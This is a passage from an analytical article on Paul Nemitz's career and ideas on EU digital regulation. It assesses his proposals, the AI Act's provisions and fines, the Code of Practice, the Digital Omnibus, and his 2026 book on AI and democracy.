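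Townsend also checked a Bloomberg article that Nemitz had cited in the paper as a sign that companies themselves were calling for legislation. According to the article, Microsoft planned to write its own rules first and expected laws a few years later.

In undated slides for a talk in Vienna, Nemitz answered the charge of over-regulation by arguing that companies often fight rules to keep selling old technology, as carmakers have done, and that innovators go unrewarded without binding law. This is plausible for a rule that creates demand for a better product, such as a cleaner engine, but less obviously true for a rule that requires companies to write an assessment.

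### Three levels of impact assessment

The paper's main practical proposal was to make impact assessments obligatory at three levels. At the first, experts working for parliaments would study a technology, ideally before its use in high-risk areas, so that legislators could decide what law it needed. European parliaments already had offices for this work. Nemitz blamed the closure of the equivalent US office on the Reagan years, but Congress closed it in 1995.

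At the second level, developers and users would assess a system's effects on democracy, the rule of law and fundamental rights before releasing or selling it, even if it processed no personal data. He wanted this at least for AI that might be used by public authorities, in politics or in services of general use. The law would set the standards, and regulators would check compliance and punish failures. Anyone could read the assessments of systems meant for public authorities or wide public use. In high-risk cases, the authority using the system would have to add its own assessment and a plan to reduce the risks.

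The third level was an individual's right to learn how an AI system works, what logic it follows and how it affects their interests. Nemitz rejected the claim that such explanations are impossible and pointed to research on interpretability. His argument for the public sector was stronger because it did not depend on that research. Authorities must give reasons for their decisions, so they cannot lawfully use a program whose decisions nobody can explain.

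He also suggested a general rule that an act illegal for a human should be illegal for an AI, leaving aside intent and negligence. He thought AI might need approval before sale and monitoring afterwards, as medicines do.

### The German Data Ethics Commission

While writing the paper, Nemitz was one of 16 members of the Data Ethics Commission, which advised the German government in 2018 and 2019. The commission called for binding law, including an EU regulation on algorithmic systems. It based its opinion on constitutional values such as human dignity, which in its view forbids total digital monitoring of a person. It sorted algorithmic systems into five levels by how likely they were to cause harm and how severe that harm would be.

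| Level | Potential for harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special rules |
| 2 | Some | Transparency duties, risk assessment, checks after launch |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Approval before launch as well |
| 4 | Serious | Continuous oversight by regulators as well |
| 5 | Untenable | Full or partial ban |

The European Commission described this scheme in its February 2020 white paper on AI. That is the clearest known route from work Nemitz took part in to the thinking behind the AI Act, but it is impossible to tell how much of the scheme was his.

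### What the AI Act contains

The AI Act of June 2024 also sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants, grade students or judge creditworthiness. It sets transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes and separate rules for general-purpose models, and adds almost no new duties for most other AI. Mantelero (2025), in *The AI Act*, calls the law a "realpolitik compromise" between fundamental rights and the expected benefits of AI. Three of the law's articles resemble proposals Nemitz made in 2018.

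Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with a machine. Unlike Nemitz's proposal, it is not limited to politics. But it exempts some law enforcement systems and cases where it is obvious that the person is dealing with a machine. It also does not make platforms responsible for every machine that communicates on them, which Nemitz had wanted.

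Article 27 introduces a fundamental rights impact assessment. Before using most kinds of high-risk system, public bodies and private providers of public services must identify who could suffer harm, how, and what they will do about it. Companies must do the same before using AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Developers and most private employers have no such duty. The assessment covers fundamental rights but not democracy or the rule of law as such. Users send the results to a regulator, and public authorities register a summary, part of which is not public for areas such as policing and migration. Nemitz had wanted deterrent sanctions, but the Act's list of fines leaves out Article 27, so any penalty depends on national law.

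Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or rights. As Nemitz proposed, the right applies whether or not the system processes personal data. The explanation covers only the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, and people have no general right to learn how the system works. EU or national law can make exceptions.

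These similarities do not show that he influenced the law. The ideas had many other supporters, and the Commission's 2021 proposal included a version of Article 50 but not the other two, which Parliament added in 2023. If he argued for those two inside the Commission, he did not get them into its draft. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk obligations by 16 months, according to The Next Web's *Von der Leyen’s AI envoy pick triggers conflict-of-interest backlash*.

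The maximum fines exceed the GDPR's. The ceiling is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. It is €15 million or 3% for breaching Article 50 or most duties on high-risk systems, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €3.5 billion for a banned practice, compared with €2 billion for the worst breaches of the GDPR. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two amounts applies. National authorities impose these fines, while the Commission can fine makers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3%. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions up to €1.5 million.

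Nemitz wrote the explanations of these penalty articles and the confidentiality article for a German commentary on the AI Act published in 2024. Its editors, Mario Martini and Christiane Wendehorst, had served with him on the Data Ethics Commission. His similar work on the GDPR was first published in 2017. Lawyers and judges are likely to consult such commentaries while case law on the AI Act is scarce, so this may turn out to be his most practical contribution to the law.

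### Books and manifestos

In May 2019, Nemitz repeated the passage on the four sources of power almost word for word for a social democratic readership in *No reason for AI and GAFAM to escape democratic oversight*. The same year, he and Arndt Kwiatkowski argued for public funding of European platforms, a remedy for corporate power that does not rely on regulation.

Nemitz then wrote *Prinzip Mensch* (2020), a book on power, freedom and democracy in the age of AI, with the journalist Matthias Pfeffer. An English edition, *The Human Imperative*, followed in 2023. In a Boston Global Forum article about the book, also titled *The Human Imperative* (2023), Nemitz summed up his position: "We cannot leave AI to self-regulation and ethics alone." The book's German title recalls *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* by the philosopher Hans Jonas, who thought that people with powerful technology should give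 more weight to bad forecasts than to good ones. Nemitz had invoked Jonas in the 2018 paper and wrote two articles on Jonas and AI in May 2023. The case for precaution is much weaker without Jonas's rule, and readers who accept the rule will give little weight to Minhas's complaint about neglected benefits.

He also worked with a Transatlantic Reflection Group on democracy and the rule of law. Nemitz (2021) recalled in *Democracy through law* that the group grew out of a conversation with Konstantinos Karachalios, an old acquaintance who directed standards work at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Its first manifesto defended democratic law-making on technology. Its second, published in October 2023, turned to enforcement and made ten recommendations. The shift was sensible, since many of Nemitz's own examples concerned laws that authorities had been slow to apply.

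In January 2024 he wrote about a possible United Nations convention on AI in *Frankfurter Hefte*, under a title that called for imposing duties on private actors. A treaty could address a weakness of purely European rules, since AI developed under laxer laws elsewhere can still affect Europeans. The role of companies was controversial at the time. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted an AI convention that lets each state choose how to deal with private companies. Nemitz was happier with the EU's AI Act, writing in the title of another 2024 article that it cements the primacy of democracy over technology.

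### Teaching and advisory posts

The 2018 paper lists him as a member of a council on extended intelligence, which the IEEE and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had set up that year. "Extended intelligence" is the idea that AI should add to what people can do together instead of replacing them. He was also an honorary fellow at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and joined the board of AAID, a Paris association that campaigns for a general standard of accountability on the internet. These posts were advisory, but they brought him into contact with engineers and campaigners.

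Throughout these years he was a visiting professor at the College of Europe in Bruges, a postgraduate school where many future EU officials study. His 2023–24 seminar, "EU Data Protection Law", covered the basic rules, privacy in electronic communications, mass surveillance and transfers of data abroad, according to the College's *EU Data Protection Law*. The College's *Academic programme LAW & LAW-ELEA 2024-2025* (2024) lists the seminar under a new name, "EU Data Protection and AI Law". He still teaches it as a 25-hour option for law students, according to the College's *Academic programme 2026-2027*.

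## Retirement and public advocacy since 2025

Nemitz retired from the Commission in 2025, but his biographies do not give the month. On 1 July 2026 Bruno Gencarelli, who had worked with him on the GDPR and the Privacy Shield, became Principal Adviser for Strategies for the Development of Justice Policies in the same DG, according to The Brussels Times' *EU law expert appointed to drive future justice reforms in Brussels* (2026). The College of Europe gives Nemitz's last title as Principal Advisor on Strategies of Justice Policy and Digitalization. Gencarelli's post is probably the same one without "Digitalization" in its name, but The Brussels Times does not mention a predecessor. If it is the same post and nobody held it in between, it was vacant for at least six months.

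### noyb and other posts

Nemitz now lives in Rome. He teaches and is connected to noyb, the Vienna group whose founder, Max Schrems, brought the case that ended the Privacy Shield. The group has filed more than 800 complaints under data protection law, according to CPDP, a privacy conference.

Nemitz apparently has some role at noyb, but it is unclear whether he is a board member. His biographies at Tech Policy Press and the Auschwitz Institute call him "Member of the Board or Trustee" of several organisations, including noyb, without saying which title belongs to which. The noyb team page lists three unpaid board members, Schrems, Christof Tschohl and Petra Leupold. Nemitz is not among them or among the listed members who elect the board. He may have joined since the page was last fully updated, as it still describes Josef Weidenholzer as a member of the European Parliament, which he left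 in 2019. But the College of Europe and the Foundation for European Progressive Studies (FEPS) also leave noyb out of their lists of Nemitz's posts. Neither noyb nor Nemitz's biographies give a starting date.

Several of his other posts concern German-Jewish history and the memory of dictatorship. He chairs the Arthur Langerman Foundation in Berlin, which looks after a collection of antisemitic images, and is a trustee of the Leo Baeck Institute in New York, a research library on German-speaking Jews. He also sits on the board of Gegen Vergessen – Für Demokratie ("Against Forgetting – For Democracy"). His interest in these subjects predates his retirement, as he wrote about the poet Rilke and the "Jewish question" in 2018 and edited a book on the historian Walter Grab in 2022. He is also Hamburg's honorary representative in Italy and to the Holy See.

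### The Code of Practice

The AI Act sets duties for makers of general-purpose AI models, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show that they comply. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting from September 2024, with contributions from nearly 1,000 companies, academics and campaigners. On 30 June 2025, shortly before the code came out, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*. They said these companies had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest draft. Amin Oueslati works on the AI Act at The Future Society, a non-profit.

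They wrote that the companies wanted a weaker code. They did not specify which provisions the companies wanted to change, so it is hard to judge how much the access mattered. Their main objection was that a few companies could override everyone else who had taken part. They also thought that some people in the EU had begun to measure the code's success by how many big American companies signed it, which let those companies bargain by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February that it would not sign, months before the text was final.

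Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission was in a stronger position than it realised. A company that does not sign the code must still obey the AI Act and show that its own methods work equally well, which takes more effort. The Commission can also give the code general validity without the companies' signatures. They added, more speculatively, that American judges might treat a refusal to follow the code as negligence if a model caused harm.

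It is unclear whether Nemitz was still in office at the time. The biography below the article describes him as retired, but Tech Policy Press may have updated it later. If he had not yet retired, he was publicly accusing his own employer of giving in to lobbyists.

The final code, published on 10 July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most powerful models. The same day, the technology trade association CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the code imposed a "disproportionate burden". It objected to the rules on external evaluations of models and to new copyright measures, including complaint procedures and requirements for search engines. It also pointed out that guidelines meant to accompany the code were still missing three weeks before the duties took effect.

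CCIA Europe thought companies that signed the EU's AI code of practice would be worse off than those that did not, while Nemitz and Oueslati had argued the opposite. The companies' decisions mostly support Nemitz and Oueslati. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Google committed to signing, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). They would probably have stayed out if that had clearly been less burdensome, although their reputations also mattered.

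The industry's complaints also suggest that it did not get everything it wanted. But the article overstated how American the opposition was. In early July the chief executives of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause in applying the AI Act and the code. One of those companies was Mistral AI, whose chief executive Nemitz and Oueslati had quoted as evidence that regulation was not Europe's key problem.

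### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of two bills. One would amend the GDPR and other laws on data and cybersecurity, and the other would amend the AI Act. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) explains that the Commission had promised to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030. The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses €5 billion and public administrations €1 billion by 2029.

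Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had made much of the political case in his 2024 report on competitiveness. He found that the EU relied on foreign countries for more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property. He also called regulatory barriers to technological innovation, including the AI Act, "onerous".

The most important change to the GDPR concerned pseudonymised data, in which aliases or codes replace names. Such data would no longer count as personal data for an organisation that was not reasonably likely to identify the people in it. The Commission said this followed a recent court ruling. AI developers would also get an exception for sensitive data that ends up in their systems incidentally, and organisations could refuse people's requests to see their own data if they considered the requests abusive.

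In *EU digital policy in 2025*, a chapter for the FEPS yearbook published in January 2026, Nemitz called the package an insufficiently considered response to Draghi and to American pressure. He took most of his detailed criticism from noyb and Schrems, and credited them. They argued that many companies might escape the GDPR altogether, that large technology companies would benefit most, and that enforcement was already weak, with fewer than 1.3% of complaints leading to fines. Nemitz should have told readers about his own connection to noyb, but he did not mention it.

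The criticism of the Commission's methods is well founded. The Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, also found that the Commission had counted savings but not the corresponding costs. For example, the Commission wanted companies that consider themselves exempt from the high-risk AI rules to stop registering their systems in an EU database. This would save about €100 per company, or €148,500 a year in total, but the Commission did not estimate the cost of weaker oversight.

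The EU's data protection authorities were more selective in their criticism than noyb. They rejected the new definition of personal data as "going far beyond a technical amendment", but supported the exception for incidental sensitive data if the Commission clarified its scope and added safeguards. They also welcomed a definition of scientific research, as long as it was precise.

The GDPR bill is still under negotiation. The national governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and clarify the rules on pseudonymisation, as White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, so the critics have persuaded the governments on their most important point. But the governments also want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, which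 Rudl (2026) criticised in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* as a weakening of data protection. GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking* counts more than 1,000 amendments proposed by Members of Parliament.

### Microsoft, Amazon and data transfers

Nemitz's chapter also attacked the Commission for buying from American companies. In 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 involved unlawful data transfers and that the Commission had too little control over what Microsoft did with the data. Nemitz thought the Commission should have switched to open-source software, as the state of Schleswig-Holstein is doing. Instead it stayed with Microsoft and signed new contracts with Amazon Web Services worth hundreds of millions of euros. He did not mention that the supervisor closed the Microsoft case in July 2025, after finding that the Commission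 had corrected the problems. The closure made his legal argument out of date, though his point about dependence on American suppliers still holds.

He also called on the Commission to revoke the adequacy decision for the United States and suspend data transfers. The decision relies partly on the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces companies' privacy promises, and the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews surveillance. Nemitz argued that neither could provide the promised oversight once President Donald Trump had set out to bring independent agencies under his control.

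This argument is serious because the Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield partly over weak independent oversight. The General Court's 2025 ruling upholding the current arrangement does not settle it, because the judges assessed the situation as it stood when the Commission adopted the decision in 2023. Nemitz also claimed that Washington could use Europeans' data to undermine their democracies, but that concerns security rather than the adequacy test, and he gave no example. He did not estimate what a suspension would cost European companies.

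The chapter ended with a programme in four parts:

1. The EU should spend much more on enforcement, so that breaking its digital laws costs more than obeying them.
2. Public authorities should buy European cloud and AI services and phase out Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and the data analysis company Palantir.
3. EU institutions and governments should audit the non-European software they depend on, and require open standards and "democracy impact assessments" when they buy or build systems.
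4. The EU should present its model of democracy and binding law as an alternative to American power politics, and suspend data transfers to the United States.

Enforcement is the most practical of these because it needs no new law. The procurement plan would take far longer, and Nemitz did not estimate the cost of either.

### The AI Act's new dates

The chapter is unreliable on the AI Act. Nemitz described a "2-3 year delay" that pushed full enforcement to 2026–2027, but those years were already in the original timetable. The Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules by up to 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI in products. He also wrote that developers of foundation models would get a grace period, but their duties had applied since August 2025 and the proposal did not suspend those duties.

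He also treated the "voluntary codes of conduct" as a temporary substitute for the law, but the Code of Practice is a way for companies to comply with duties that already bind them. He contrasted the code with the AI Act's 7% fines, which apply to banned practices and not to general-purpose models. He complained that fundamental rights impact assessments were missing or diluted, but the Act does not require model makers to carry these out. Although he attributed much of this to unnamed critics, the mistakes are surprising from someone who had written a legal commentary on the Act's fines.

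Parliament and the Council agreed on the AI bill on 7 May 2026, and it took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The main dates appear in publications by the leasing industry association Leaseurope and the law firms COBALT and Abreu Advogados (*Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026).

| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
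| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Two additional banned practices | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start applying when technical standards were ready, with a final deadline. Nemitz objected that industry representatives were blocking those standards and could therefore decide when a democratic law applied. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which removes that problem, but companies still got the extra time.

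In *How to Confront the Threat of AI Dictatorship*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Nemitz responded to news of the delay by saying that "people get the policy they voted for". He blamed American pressure and the more right-wing Parliament elected in 2024. He said the conservative European People's Party now had to choose between working with the other centrist parties and relying on the far right. He recalled that Viviane Reding, who had pushed the GDPR forward, was herself a conservative.

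He also complained that the simplification proposals had little empirical basis and catered to a feeling of overregulation. Yet he argued in the same interview that lawmakers should be able to regulate AI before there is empirical evidence of harm, if they have good scientific reasons to expect a serious danger. Otherwise, he said, the law would have to wait for the catastrophe. He in effect wants more evidence to relax a rule than to introduce one. That is defensible for harms that are hard to reverse, such as the loss of democracy under total surveillance, but it would also make unnecessary rules hard to repeal.

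### *The Open Future and its Enemies*

The new book appeared in April 2026 with financial support from the European Parliament. Nemitz wrote it with Matthias Pfeffer, his co-author on *Prinzip Mensch*, and Jürgen Pfeffer, a professor of computational social science in Munich who is not related to Matthias. The title alludes to the philosopher Karl Popper's *The Open Society and Its Enemies*.

In *The Open Future and its Enemies*, Pfeffer, Pfeffer and Nemitz (2026) argue that nobody can calculate the future, because people can always make new decisions and imagine things that do not yet exist. They also draw on quantum physics and on Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's results on the limits of formal proof and computation. They conclude that companies promising to predict and optimise society with AI offer false security and gain power to monitor and manipulate people. In their view, an "AI dictatorship"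 would need only an alliance of very rich companies and powerful states, not superintelligence.

The mathematics adds little to this. Gödel and Turing showed that some problems have no general solution by formal methods, but that does not prevent a machine from making useful forecasts or outperforming people, and a company can gain a lot of power from predictions that are only fairly accurate. The political argument is stronger because it depends on who controls the technology, not on what AI can never do.

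The book calls for "smart regulation" that restricts dominant companies while giving smaller ones more freedom. It argues that competition authorities should be able to stop a company from becoming dominant even if it has not abused its power. It also proposes penalties for lying to EU lawmakers, and independent checks on AI before it goes on sale, like those for cars. Its claim that the AI Act requires no such checks, even for high-risk systems, is too sweeping. Many developers can assess their own high-risk systems, but the Act requires outside assessment for some, including AI in certain medical devices.

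The most useful legal proposals concern enforcement. Under the GDPR, regulators can act, individuals can sue, and campaign groups can often bring cases. It is less clear whether someone who complains to an authority under the AI Act can go to court to force it to act. Pfeffer and colleagues argue that the authority should have to follow up the complaint in at least some cases involving fundamental rights. They want all EU digital laws to allow the same three kinds of enforcement as the GDPR.

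They also show how little governments spend on reducing their dependence on American companies. The German federal budget for 2024 set aside €117.7 million for digital sovereignty, data infrastructure and AI, while Microsoft received €204.5 million for licences. They suggest that readers can help by choosing services such as Signal and Mastodon, persuading schools and employers to use open-source software, and joining political parties.

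Nemitz was more hopeful about American companies in *A post-Trump world of AI and democracy with Europe in the lead*, published in The Progressive Post on 6 May 2026. OpenAI had called for widely shared prosperity, public input and audits of AI in a policy paper, and he took this as a sign that Silicon Valley was preparing for politics after Trump. He wanted Europe to "stop apologising for its regulatory approach" and invite OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to a transatlantic convention to agree on binding rules. But he warned that after Mark Zuckerberg called for new internet rules in 2019, years of lobbying against them followed.
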